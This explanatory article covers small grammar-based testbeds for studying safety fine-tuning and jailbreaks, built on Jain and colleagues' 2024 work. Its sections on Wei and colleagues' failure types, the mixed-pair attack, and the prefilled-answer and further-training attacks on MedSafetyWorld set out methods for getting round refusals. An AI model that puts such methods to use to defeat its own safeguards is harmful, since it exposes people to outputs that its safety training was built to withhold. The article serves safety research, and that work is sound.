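# Synthetic grammar-based testbeds for studying jailbreaks and adversarial inputs to language models

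## What a grammar-based testbed is and why researchers build one

A grammar-based testbed is a small language model that a researcher trains from scratch on an artificial language to study how safety training works and how it fails. The researcher writes the rules of the language, decides which instructions count as unsafe, teaches the model to refuse them, and then builds inputs that get past the refusal. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built a testbed that covers all of these steps in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. Their model has about three million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with several billion in an ordinary open chat model, and it handles only short strings of symbols. But its makers know exactly what went into its training, which no one knows about a commercial chatbot.

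### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, in which each position in the text can draw information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. Developers train these models in stages.

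In pre-training, the model learns grammar, facts and a wide range of skills by predicting the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning, also called instruction fine-tuning, then trains it on examples that pair an instruction with a suitable answer, so that users can call on those skills by asking. Neither stage restricts what users may ask for. Jain and colleagues note that the model will attempt any task that someone can phrase as an instruction, as long as it has the relevant skill.

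Safety fine-tuning adds the restriction. Typically, people rank several answers to the same prompt by safety, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones, which are normal answers to safe requests and refusals of unsafe ones. Deployed models tend to phrase refusals in a few stock ways. The fine-tuning dataset is usually far smaller and less varied than the pre-training dataset, and some attacks exploit this difference.

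Commercial training has become more elaborate. Park's (2026) university lecture, *Post-Training of Large Language Models*, covers supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, direct preference optimisation and newer reinforcement-learning methods whose reward comes from other AI systems or automatic checks. The 2024 testbed uses the simpler scheme of pre-training, instruction tuning and safety fine-tuning, which makes it easier to tell how each stage changed the weights.

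### Jailbreaks and adversarial inputs

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call anything that safety training teaches a model to avoid "restricted behaviour". They define a jailbreak as sending a modified prompt P′ in place of a prompt P that asks for restricted behaviour, in an attempt to get an on-topic answer to P. Their attacker works through a chat window and cannot see the model's weights or training data. The attack succeeds if the model answers the original request. They did not score how good or accurate the answer was, because they wanted to study how attacks get around the refusal.

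Adversarial examples are an older idea than jailbreaks and are familiar from image recognition, where a small, calculated change to a picture makes a classifier mislabel it. Wei and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose, since an adversarial example causes a mistake while a jailbreak draws out something the model is able to do. Jailbreaks also tend to be readable, and the same method often works for many requests. Jain and colleagues add that attacks found by numerical optimisation often contain gibberish, which a simple filter for improbable text can catch, but that jailbreaks in natural language get through such filters. In work on testbeds, "adversarial input" usually covers any input built to defeat the model's refusal, including jailbreaks, and "adversarial attack" means the optimised kind.

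Why do jailbreaks work at all? Wei and colleagues proposed two failure types, and the 2024 testbed takes its design from them.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe. A prompt can combine something the model should do with something it should refuse, so that refusing would go against behavior that earlier training heavily rewarded. Mismatched generalization arises because pre-training covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training. The model may understand a request in a rare language or unusual encoding that the safety data didn't include, and so answer as if it had no safety training.

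Wei and colleagues gathered their evidence by trying 30 attack methods on three leading models of early 2023 (GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo), using 32 harmful prompts drawn from the developers' own safety tests. For each model and prompt, at least one attack worked. They also tested 317 prompts they had not looked at while designing the attacks, and at least one attack worked for 96% of these on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude v1.3. Models several generations newer take more effort to break, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) still records universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across many categories of harmful request) in every system the institute tested. Computer Weekly reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations. *CCFC* (2025), a paper on defences,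 still attributes jailbreaks to conflicting goals, in this case a tension between following instructions and obeying safety restrictions.

The two failure types remained hypotheses because Wei and colleagues could not look inside the models they tested. In one control, they replaced the key instructions of an attack with their opposites, and GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 gave no restricted answers, which fits the idea of competing objectives. But the claim that a certain kind of input lay outside the safety data was only a plausible guess, since the companies do not publish those data. Wei and colleagues described themselves as "limited to indirect confirmation" and called for open replications of safety-trained models, which a testbed provides on a small scale.

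### The grammar

The artificial language comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, a formalism that the textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, credits to Booth in 1969. It has four parts:

- a set N of non-terminals, symbols that still await expansion;
- a set Σ of terminals, the tokens that appear in the finished string;
- a set R of rules, each written A → β [p], which allow a program to replace the non-terminal A with the sequence β (any mix of terminals and non-terminals) and give the probability p of choosing that replacement;
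- a start symbol S, also called the root.

The probabilities of the rules for each non-terminal add up to 1. "Context-free" means the choice of rule for a non-terminal does not depend on the symbols around it. To generate a string, a program starts from the root and keeps replacing non-terminals until only terminals remain. The probability of the derivation is the product of the probabilities of the rules it used.

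Three rules are enough for a complete, if tiny, language:

- S → A A [1.0]
- A → a b [0.7]
- A → b [0.3]

In the derivation of the string "a b b", the root S becomes A A with probability 1.0, the left A becomes "a b" with probability 0.7, and the right A becomes "b" with probability 0.3. The derivation has probability 1.0 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each string in this grammar has only one derivation, and the whole language fits in a table. In larger grammars, a string can have several derivations, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

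| String | Probability |
|---|---|
| a b a b | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| a b b | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| b a b | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| b b | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |

The grammar also fixes the correct next-token probabilities at every position, a reference that doesn't exist for English. Strings that begin with "a b" have a total probability of 0.70, and the one that continues with "a" has a probability of 0.49. After "a b", a model that has learned this language perfectly should therefore give "a" a probability of 0.49 / 0.70 = 0.7.

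Some security tools also use grammars, but only to generate test inputs. The terminals are English words and phrases, and the tool expands the grammar into many variants of an attack prompt, then sends them to an already trained model to find out which ones succeed. In a testbed, the grammar also generates the training data, whereas these tools test models whose training is unknown. The word "synthetic" causes a similar confusion. Wei and colleagues call their 317 extra prompts a synthetic dataset because GPT-4 wrote them, but the prompts are English requests meant for commercial models.

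### From in-context learning to safety

Researchers used artificial languages to study other questions before applying them to refusal. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) studied why language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Real pre-training data were too messy to answer this, so they generated data from hidden Markov models, which move at random through a chain of unseen states and emit a token at each step. For every document, the researchers drew a "concept" that set the probabilities of moving between states, and a network could predict the document well only by inferring the concept. Networks trained on these documents did learn from examples in the prompt, and experiments that altered the data showed that the concept structure was crucial. The networks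 also showed some oddities of large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples, which was encouraging for the method because nobody had designed the data to produce them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied context-free grammars, whose strings have the structure of trees rather than chains. They argued that explaining how a network performs a task requires a known algorithm to compare its internal states with, and that no such algorithm exists for most of the impressive abilities of language models. Context-free grammars can be analysed with dynamic programming, a textbook method that analyses a long string by combining the analyses of shorter stretches. A grammar of English from an annotated corpus was too easy, since its sentences averaged 28 tokens and a network with about 100,000 parameters could learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote harder grammars,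 seven levels deep, with strings of up to 729 tokens whose structure cannot be determined from a few neighbouring symbols. Transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 learned to produce valid strings. A linear readout of their internal states recovered the non-terminals almost perfectly, although the training data contained only finished strings.

This line of work has continued without any connection to safety. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) provides a theory for Allen-Zhu and Li's results. It gives an explicit construction in which attention heads collect information from the lower nodes of the tree to identify the node above them. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) studies how networks learn to parse and how much data they need, which earlier studies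 had left open. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes a transformer that infers from the context alone whether a simple or a complex PCFG produced it.

Grammar-based work on safety grew out of work on fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) put extra tokens in front of grammar-generated strings to name a task, such as counting how often a certain symbol occurs, and compared models before and after further training. They found that fine-tuning mostly added a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stayed intact. If safety fine-tuning works the same way, a model that refuses an unsafe instruction can still carry it out, and an attacker only has to find a way around the wrapper. Two of the researchers, Samyak Jain and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, went on to lead the 2024 study, which added instructions designated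 as unsafe, a refusal, and attacks modelled on the two failure types.

### What an artificial language makes possible

The researcher knows the whole training distribution, which in the extreme case is a finite list. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses four sentence forms, each with 40 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 80,000 possible strings, and generates all 320,000. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) even omits the usual special tokens for unknown words and padding so that the training data follow the grammar as closely as possible. In jailbreak research, this knowledge matters most for studying mismatched generalization, because that explanation depends on something being missing from the safety data. Wei and colleagues could say only that such a gap was likely, whereas Jain and colleagues created one by keeping certain tokens out of safety fine-tuning.

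A grammar-based testbed also defines "unsafe" exactly. Judging the outputs of commercial models takes human labour. Wei and colleagues labelled more than 5,000 by hand, with a third category for answers that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear success. In the 2024 testbed, a rule determines whether an instruction is unsafe, and both the refusal and the full answer are known token by token, so a program can score every output by comparing it with them.

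An attack in the testbed is a recipe for sampling inputs, so a researcher can generate as many examples as the statistics require. Jain and colleagues evaluated each type of jailbreak on 1,000 fresh samples. Training is also fast, with pre-training and instruction tuning together taking a little over eight hours on a single workstation graphics card. Researchers can therefore retrain the same model with one change, such as a different safety method or learning rate, and attribute the difference in behaviour to that change. They can also keep a copy of the model from just before safety fine-tuning. Meta has not officially released that intermediate version of Llama 2, its family of open models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of safety training from the effect of instruction tuning.

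### What it gives up

The largest loss in a grammar-based testbed is meaning. A grammar describes only the form of strings, so an unsafe instruction in the testbed is a combination of arbitrary symbols that the researcher has marked as forbidden. The model has to learn which combinations are forbidden, but it never has to recognise that an action would hurt someone. Attacks that depend on such recognition, such as presenting a harmful request as fiction, therefore have at best a loose counterpart. A PCFG is also a crude description of form. A plain PCFG expands a noun phrase with the same probabilities wherever the phrase appears, so it cannot express differences between subjects and objects. In a corpus of recorded conversations that Jurafsky and Martin cite, 91% of grammatical subjects are pronouns, compared with 34% of objects.

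A small testbed also loses the effects of scale. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted some of their encoded requests simply because it could not read them, while the more capable GPT-4 could read them and sometimes complied. Some weaknesses therefore appear only once a model has the abilities they depend on. A model with three million parameters and a handful of tasks is unlikely to show such a weakness unless its designer builds in the required ability.

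Nothing in the testbed is dangerous, so researchers can publish every attack in full, whereas Wei and colleagues withheld the prompts for their strongest attacks. But for the same reason, the testbed can't measure how severe an attack is. A successful attack only makes the model produce a string of symbols when it should have refused, and every success counts the same.

The design also risks circularity, because Jain and colleagues built their jailbreaks to match the failure types of Wei and colleagues. The success of such a jailbreak is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that attacks on commercial models succeed for the same reason. But the designers did not choose how the network would represent those inputs internally, so studying these representations can teach them something they did not build in. The researchers claim no more than this. The 2023 study of fine-tuning aims to develop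 "concrete hypotheses" that can guide later experiments, and does not promise an accurate explanation of large models. In their conference slides on the 2024 testbed, Jain and colleagues likewise speak of "plausible hypotheses", and add that they checked some of them on Llama.

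## Designing the artificial language and deciding what counts as unsafe

In their conference slides, Jain and colleagues say they wanted the artificial language of their 2024 testbed to give them fine control over which samples are safe and what type of jailbreak an input represents. They achieved this by splitting every instruction into an operator, which states what to do, and an operand, which states what to do it to. In "Tell me how to design a bike", "design" is the operator and "bike" is the operand. Real requests contain much more than an operator and an operand, but Jain and colleagues argue that a large share of them fit the pattern. In the artificial language, task tokens represent the operator and a string of text tokens represents the operand.

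A sample consists of two task tokens, 15 to 25 text tokens, and an answer as long as the text, with marker symbols between the parts. The task tokens are symbols such as an opening bracket or a pound sign, and the text tokens are short codes such as "2n" or "3b". One task token would be enough to state an instruction, but Jain and colleagues used two so that they could later put a permitted task and a forbidden one in the same input, as jailbreaks with competing objectives do.

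### Tasks as relabellings

The task tokens follow earlier work on how transformers combine skills. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) put a series of task tokens before a string of six data tokens and trained a model to apply the named functions one after another. Each task token names exactly one function, so the input specifies the task unambiguously. With an English prompt, a wrong answer may just be due to unclear wording.

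One family of functions in that study consists of bijections, or one-to-one relabellings. The 2024 testbed uses only this family. Each task token stands for a bijection f: V → V, where V is the vocabulary of the text. The bijection replaces each text token separately with a token from V, and no two different tokens share a replacement. For task tokens f₁ and f₂ and a text t₁ t₂ … tₙ, the correct answer is f₂(f₁(t₁)) f₂(f₁(t₂)) … f₂(f₁(tₙ)).

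A language with four text tokens (p, q, r and s) and two task tokens (F and G) is small enough to write out in full. F replaces each text token with the next one in the alphabet, except s, which becomes p. G swaps p and q and leaves r and s unchanged.

| Token | F | G | F, then G | G, then F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | q | q | p | r |
| q | r | p | r | q |
| r | s | r | s | s |
| s | p | s | q | p |

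Given the instruction "F G" and the text "p s r p", F turns the text into "q p s q", and G turns that into the answer, "p q s p". Swapping the task tokens changes the answer to "r p s r", so a model has to learn their order as well as their meanings. The last two columns each contain every token exactly once, which shows that two relabellings in a row make another relabelling. An instruction with two tasks is therefore the same kind of operation as an instruction with one. Ramesh and colleagues chose the family for this property.

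Relabellings make automatic scoring easy, but they capture little of what a verb like "design" involves. Each answer token depends only on the text token in the same position, and the task doesn't require the model to plan or to combine parts of the text.

### Growing the text

The text comes from a layered PCFG of the kind Allen-Zhu and Li designed. Its symbols are arranged in levels, with the root at the top and the finished tokens at the bottom. Every rule replaces a symbol with symbols from the next level down, and no symbol occurs on two levels. Each finished token therefore has exactly one ancestor on every higher level. The safety labels of the 2024 testbed depend on a given level, such as the third, having a fixed set of symbols, which it would not have in a grammar with recursive rules.

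Jain and colleagues gave their grammars six levels, partly to follow Allen-Zhu and Li's design choices and partly to keep the text to a manageable length. Text generated from the root is 50 to 75 tokens long, and for pre-training they cut a random window of 15 to 25 tokens from it. This matches the length of the text used in safety fine-tuning, which is generated from a symbol on the third level and is already 15 to 25 tokens long. Without the cut, the pre-training text would have been longer than the safety fine-tuning text, and the model could have responded to the difference in length.

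All rules for a given symbol have the same probability. Allen-Zhu and Li explain in a footnote that they chose this because rules with a very low probability make a grammar harder to learn, require larger networks and longer training, and complicate the study of what the network has learned. Their results also held for uneven probabilities, as long as the imbalance was not severe. Jain and colleagues kept the probabilities equal for simplicity and left other settings to future work. Their language therefore has none of the rare constructions found in real text, so jailbreaks that rely on unusual phrasing have no direct counterpart in it.

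### Four grammars for one set of task tokens

Because a relabelling acts on one token at a time, a model trained on a language with a single grammar could answer perfectly by memorising what each text token becomes under each pair of task tokens. It could ignore the rest of the text and would not need to use anything it had learned about the grammar.

To prevent this shortcut, Jain and colleagues used four grammars in pre-training and instruction tuning. The grammars differ only at the lowest level, where the tokens appear, and the same task token stands for a different relabelling in each. In the toy language, F might turn p into q in one grammar and into s in another. To apply F to p, a model must then work out from the neighbouring tokens which grammar produced the text.

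How much context the model needs depends on how much the grammars overlap. A token that occurs in only one grammar is enough to identify that grammar. If all four grammars produced the same strings, no amount of context would show which relabelling applies. Jain and colleagues made sure the grammars did not overlap completely.

Safety fine-tuning uses only the first of the four grammars to keep that stage simple, so the model gets no refusal training on text from the other three.

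### Making harm depend on the pair

Jain and colleagues start from three requests: "Design a bomb", "Design a cycle" and "Provide the history of bombs". Only the first is unsafe. It shares its operator ("design") with the second and its operand ("bomb") with the third, so neither part alone determines whether a request is harmful. If harm depended only on the task tokens, the model could learn to refuse by checking for a few forbidden symbols. If it depended only on the text, the model would refuse every mention of a bomb, including the request for history.

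However, some words, such as "destroy", appear in unsafe requests far more often than others, such as "purchase". The testbed therefore needed a rule under which harm depends on the combination, but some task tokens appear in unsafe combinations more often than others.

The rule uses the third level of the grammar, where Jain and colleagues divided the non-terminals into safe-dominant nodes, which represent the cycle, and unsafe-dominant nodes, which represent the bomb. To make a sample for safety fine-tuning, a program picks one of these nodes and generates text from it. The model receives only the resulting tokens and has to identify the node's group from them.

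The third level was a compromise. At the second level, fewer non-terminals would determine whether a sample is safe, which would make the task too easy. Below the third level, the text would be too short.

The language has twelve task tokens, two of which Jain and colleagues kept out of safety fine-tuning for use in an attack. Of the other ten, two are always safe and two are always unsafe. The remaining six are safe with text from a safe-dominant node and unsafe with text from an unsafe-dominant node.

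The ten task tokens therefore fall into three groups:

- Two are always unsafe, because they are unsafe even with safe-dominant text. They behave like "destroy".
- Two are always safe, because they are safe even with unsafe-dominant text. They behave like "provide the history of".
- The remaining 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 are safe with safe-dominant text and unsafe with unsafe-dominant text. They behave like "design".

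Without the nesting, a task token could be unsafe with a cycle but safe with a bomb, and it's hard to think of an English verb that works that way.

The model learns to carry out the two relabellings as before when an instruction is safe, and to output the null token in every position of the answer when it is unsafe. If "F G" with the text "p s r p" were unsafe in the toy language, the correct response would be four null tokens instead of "p q s p". This fixed refusal imitates the stock phrases that commercial chatbots use to refuse requests.

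### Counting the pairs

An instruction contains two task tokens, and one may be safe with the given text while the other is unsafe. Jain and colleagues call an instruction safe only if both tokens are safe with the text, and unsafe only if both are unsafe.

If the same task token may appear twice, ten task tokens give 10 × 10 = 100 ordered pairs. When the text grew from a safe-dominant node, eight of the tokens are safe and two are unsafe, so 8 × 8 = 64 pairs are safe, 2 × 2 = 4 are unsafe, and the other 32 mix a safe token with an unsafe one. With unsafe-dominant text, 4 pairs are safe, 64 are unsafe and 32 are mixed. Mixed pairs never receive a label, so safety fine-tuning gives the model no guidance on them, and they later serve as one of the attacks.

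The same 100 pairs, sorted by the kinds of task token they contain, show how much work the text does:

| Task tokens in the pair | Ordered pairs | With safe-dominant text | With unsafe-dominant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 4 | safe | safe |
| One always safe, one text-dependent | 24 | safe | no label |
| Both text-dependent | 36 | safe | unsafe |
| One always unsafe, one text-dependent | 24 | no label | unsafe |
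| Both always unsafe | 4 | unsafe | unsafe |
| One always safe, one always unsafe | 8 | no label | no label |

Only the 36 pairs of text-dependent task tokens change from safe to unsafe depending on the text. The two kinds of text give 68 + 68 = 136 labelled combinations. If all of them were equally common, a model that used only the task tokens could classify at most 100 correctly (74%), while one that used only the text, and refused whenever it came from an unsafe-dominant node, would classify 128 correctly (94%).

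That second figure is uncomfortably high. It means that a model could follow a crude rule ("refuse anything about bombs") and be wrong on only eight combinations: four safe pairs with unsafe-dominant text and four unsafe pairs with safe-dominant text. The models that Jain and colleagues trained scored above 98% on both safe and unsafe instructions, so they had probably learned the exceptions too. Scoring the eight exceptions separately would test this more directly. A designer could also make the crude rule less accurate by sampling the exceptions more often than their share of the combinations.

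### Harm as the direction of a question

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented medical world, MedSafetyWorld, as its testbed. The safety of a statement or question in this world depends on whether it runs from cause to effect or from effect to cause.

The world contains 10,000 compounds and 1,500 outcomes. A program draws links between them mostly at random: 20,000 in which one compound leads to an outcome and 6,000 in which two compounds together do so. It also marks a random share of the outcomes as unsafe. It builds the compounds' names from drug-like syllables ("carvoraidon") and the outcomes' names from medical-sounding phrases ("acute appetite loss"). It then writes every link in English using a large pool of templates, with 1,400 different sentences for each link in its basic form. The model therefore reads something close to ordinary prose about invented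 pharmacology.

Two directions and two kinds of outcome give four categories, of which only one counts as harmful:

| Direction | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, from compound to outcome | "Drug A leads to lower blood pressure" (benign) | "Drug B leads to heart failure" (benign) |
| Reverse, from outcome to compound | "Lower blood pressure can be produced by drug A" (benign) | "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" (harmful) |

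Li and colleagues treat forward statements about unsafe outcomes as benign because patients have good reason to ask about side effects, including whether two drugs are dangerous together. Reverse statements about unsafe outcomes tell the reader how to cause harm. This distinction only roughly matches real medicine. A doctor who wants to know what caused a patient's heart failure asks in the reverse direction, and one of the harmful examples in the training text is written as a clinical case report. A persistent malicious user could also ask forward questions about one compound after another and compile the forbidden list from the answers.

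But the definition allows an experiment that the 2024 testbed was not designed for. Harmful and benign statements about an unsafe outcome describe the same link, so a model trained only on the benign statements has the information it needs to give a harmful answer. Li and colleagues could therefore test whether removing harmful text from the training data is enough to prevent harmful answers. They pre-trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens, using several versions of the data, and then trained every model to answer questions and refuse harmful ones.

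All the models refused harmful questions asked directly. Li and colleagues then used two indirect tests. In one, they supplied the opening word or marker of the model's answer, and in the other, they trained the model further on harmless questions. They counted a harmful answer only if it named the correct compound.

| Pre-training data | Harmful answers with a supplied opening | Harmful answers after further training | Accuracy on safe questions |
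|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.46% |
| Harmful statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| All mentions of unsafe outcomes removed | near zero | near zero | 53.89% |
| Harmful statements removed, safety verdicts inserted | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The models had evidently learned to follow the links backwards. Removing every mention of an unsafe outcome stopped this, but it also removed much of the knowledge the models needed to answer safe questions. Li and colleagues propose the version with safety verdicts, in which they follow every short stretch of pre-training text with a judgement of whether it was safe, to train the model to check its own output.

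A harmful answer counts only if it is correct, so a low rate of harmful answers can mean either that the model refused or that it had not learned the compound. The second explanation is more likely for models whose training data left out unsafe outcomes. The 2024 testbed avoids this ambiguity because its model is trained on all the relabellings during instruction tuning, so a later failure to produce an unsafe answer is not due to lack of training.

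The two designs also differ in what makes "unsafe" hard to learn. In MedSafetyWorld, the model has to memorize which of 1,500 named outcomes are unsafe, while in the 2024 testbed it has to infer a hidden symbol from the text and combine it with the task tokens. Li and colleagues also built a harder version of MedSafetyWorld, which adds 8,500 intermediate bodily changes between compounds and outcomes, so the model must chain two steps to produce a harmful answer. This version was too unstable for their tests that involved further training.

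### Design errors and how they show

Design mistakes in an artificial language are hard to spot because they tend to raise the model's scores. A researcher may assume that a model has learned the task when it has only found a shortcut, and go on to study a mechanism that has little to do with the research question.

A grammar can be too easy, like the grammar of English that Allen-Zhu and Li rejected, in which neighbouring words often reveal the structure. For example, an adverb followed by an adjective can only be part of an adjective phrase. The hardest of their own grammars have only three symbols on each level below the root, so the same short sequence can arise in many ways. One sign of an easy grammar is that a much smaller network learns it just as well, whereas networks much smaller than the smallest GPT-2 failed on Allen-Zhu and Li's hardest grammar.

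A model can also produce flawless strings by memorising a small stock of them. Allen-Zhu and Li checked for this with the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. Similarly, a model that draws on a limited stock of strings will soon repeat itself, so if a large sample contains no repeats, the stock must be very large. Their hardest grammar can generate more than 10⁸⁰ strings, so a model that has learned it should almost never repeat one.

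Jain and colleagues closed a shortcut by using four grammars, one that an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed. With one grammar, each text token always has the same correct replacement, so a model can ignore context and still get every answer right. Shuffling the text tokens could expose this, because it destroys the grammar but leaves each token's correct replacement unchanged. If accuracy stays perfect on shuffled text, the model was probably not using the grammar. With four grammars, an ordinary accuracy score is enough to reveal the shortcut. When a text token is equally common in all four and has a different replacement in each, a model that ignores its neighbours can be right only one time in four.

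Accidental regularities in the data cause similar trouble, and Jain and colleagues planted one on purpose in their 2023 study of fine-tuning. They pre-trained a model to count how often certain letters occur in a string, with nearly all the practice on the letter a and only 0.1% on b. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that contained exactly one more b than a. The model did well only on test strings with the same regularity, where it could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. When b had been common in pre-training and some of the fine-tuning strings lacked the regularity, the model did well on test strings with or without it. The researchers could tell the two cases apart by generating test strings without the regularity, which is easy with a grammar and difficult with text from the web.

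The 2024 design does not rule out the risk that models memorise combinations. Ramesh and colleagues trained models on chains of five relabellings, of which 3,125 were possible. Models that output the result of every step could handle almost all the chains after training on about 100 of them. Models that gave only the final answer failed on new chains even after training on 2,000. Such a model has to do all the steps in a single pass through its layers. To apply F and then G, it must compute F in an earlier layer than G, so applying G and then F requires another copy of F in a layer after G. Ramesh and colleagues proved that a network able to do this exists, but training did not produce one, and the models seem to have memorised the chains they had seen.

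The 2024 testbed also requires only the final answer. Twelve task tokens form just 144 ordered pairs in each grammar, and with tens of millions of training samples, the model has almost certainly seen every pair many times. It could therefore reach high accuracy on new text by storing each pair as a separate relabelling. Testing the model on a few pairs held out of training would show whether it does this.

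Whether a model memorises pairs of tasks or treats the two tasks separately matters for the attacks. A mixed pair is meant to present the model with a permitted task and a forbidden task at once. But a model that has memorised pairs may treat the mixed pair as one more task that safety training never covered, which is closer to mismatched generalization than to competing objectives. Ramesh and colleagues' results suggest that having one task token relabel the text and the other reorder it could make a model treat the two tasks separately. With 25 functions of each kind, their models needed training on only 250 of the 625 combinations to handle all of them, even when the models gave only the final answer.

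## Training a small model to follow instructions and then to refuse

For their 2024 testbed, Jain and colleagues first trained a new network on the four grammars and the relabellings for 100,000 steps. They then trained it for 10,000 steps to respond to unsafe instructions with null tokens. They repeated this second run with each combination of three training methods and two learning rates, and compared the six resulting models with the model from the first run.

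### The network and its first 100,000 steps

The network is a minGPT, a compact open-source version of the GPT design. It represents each token as a vector of 192 numbers, which passes through six transformer blocks. Each block has six attention heads followed by two multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. The first MLP layer expands the vector to 768 numbers, a smooth threshold function called GELU transforms them, and the second reduces the vector to 192 numbers again.

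Each block has four 192 × 192 attention matrices, with 147,456 weights in total, and two 192 × 768 MLP matrices, with 294,912. The six blocks therefore contain about 2.65 million of the model's three million parameters. Two thirds of these weights are in the MLP layers, where Jain and colleagues later looked for the effects of safety training.

The testbed merges pre-training and instruction tuning, which commercial developers usually keep separate. One probability sets how often the network trains on predicting the text tokens, and another sets how often it trains on predicting the answer. Training starts mostly on text and shifts steadily towards answers. Jain and colleagues found that this gradual shift stabilised training and helped the model predict answers correctly. But because the two stages have no clean boundary, the testbed is poorly suited to studying what instruction tuning alone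 changes.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, rises to 10⁻³ over the first 10,000 steps and then falls along a cosine curve to 10⁻⁶. The network therefore makes large adjustments while it learns the grammars and small ones while it learns the relabellings. It trains on 512 samples per step, or 51.2 million in all.

Safety fine-tuning uses a much lower learning rate, which starts at 10⁻⁴ ("medium") or 10⁻⁵ ("small") and falls to 10⁻⁷. This limits how much the network can change, because Adam, the update rule that Jain and colleagues used, moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step. The sum of the learning rates over all steps is therefore a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move. The sum is about 50 for the long training run, 0.5 for safety fine-tuning at the medium rate and 0.05 at the small rate, so the ceiling for safety fine-tuning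 is about 1% or 0.1% as high. Jain and colleagues conclude that safety fine-tuning changes the weights only minimally, and their learning-rate schedule is probably part of the reason.

### Three ways to teach a refusal

Every example in safety fine-tuning has an input x and a preferred answer y⁺. Two of the three methods also use a rejected answer y⁻. For an unsafe instruction, the preferred answer is a row of null tokens and the rejected answer is the correct relabelling. For a safe instruction, the two are swapped.

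The losses are easiest to read with two abbreviations. ℓ(y) is the cross-entropy loss of the network on an answer y to the input x. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each token of y, averaged over the tokens. It is zero if the network is certain of y and grows without limit as y becomes less probable. ℓ₀(y) is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the network from just before safety fine-tuning. Averaged over the dataset, the three methods have these objectives:

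- Supervised safety fine-tuning (SSFT) minimises ℓ(y⁺).
- Unlearning minimises ℓ(y⁺) − γ ℓ(y⁻).
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) maximises log σ(m), where m = β [ℓ₀(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁺)] − γ [ℓ₀(y⁻) − ℓ(y⁻)].

The researcher chooses the positive coefficients β and γ, and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

SSFT trains the model only to imitate the preferred answer. Unlearning also lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Because ℓ(y⁻) has no upper limit, a large γ could make that term outweigh the one for the preferred answer. Jain and colleagues kept γ at 0.1 for the medium learning rate and 0.01 for the small one.

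DPO compares the model with the frozen copy. The bracket after β measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become since safety fine-tuning began, and the bracket after γ measures the same for the rejected answer. DPO usually gives both brackets the same coefficient. Here β is 0.1, while γ is 0.01 at the medium rate and 0.002 at the small rate, so the rejected answer counts a tenth or a fiftieth as much as the preferred one.

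With these settings, DPO comes close to unlearning. Written as a loss to minimise, −log σ(m), DPO has the gradient

(1 − σ(m)) · β · [∇ℓ(y⁺) − (γ/β) ∇ℓ(y⁻)].

The expression in square brackets is the gradient of the unlearning loss with γ/β in place of γ. At the medium rate, γ/β is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1, the coefficient that Jain and colleagues chose for unlearning. For any single example and the same weights, the gradients of the two methods therefore point in the same direction. They differ in the factor 1 − σ(m), which shrinks DPO's gradient on examples that the network has already learned.

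If the loss on the null tokens falls from 8 to 0 during training and the loss on the relabelled answer rises from 0 to 5, m grows from 0 to 0.1 × 8 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.85, and the factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.3. Unlearning has no factor that shrinks in this way. Comparing the two methods in this testbed mostly tests the effect of that shrinking factor, and provides little evidence about DPO with its usual single coefficient.

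### Scores that add up to more than 100%

Jain and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 new samples. They scored each answer by the share of its tokens that matched a target. For unsafe instructions they used two targets, the null tokens and the full relabelled answer. All figures are percentages, and the last column adds the two scores for unsafe instructions.

| Method | Learning rate | Safe: full answer | Unsafe: null tokens | Unsafe: full answer | Unsafe scores added |
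|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | medium | 99.8 | 99.9 | 5.0 | 104.9 |
| Unlearning | small | 99.7 | 99.9 | 31.2 | 131.1 |
| DPO | medium | 98.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 | 111.4 |
| DPO | small | 98.7 | 100.0 | 40.7 | 140.7 |
| SSFT | medium | 99.9 | 99.8 | 51.6 | 151.4 |
| SSFT | small | 99.7 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 172.8 |

The scores for full answers to safe instructions and for null tokens on unsafe ones are almost the same across methods, partly because Jain and colleagues searched for values of β and γ that brought both close to 100%. Only the score for full answers to unsafe instructions separates the methods, and it is hard to interpret.

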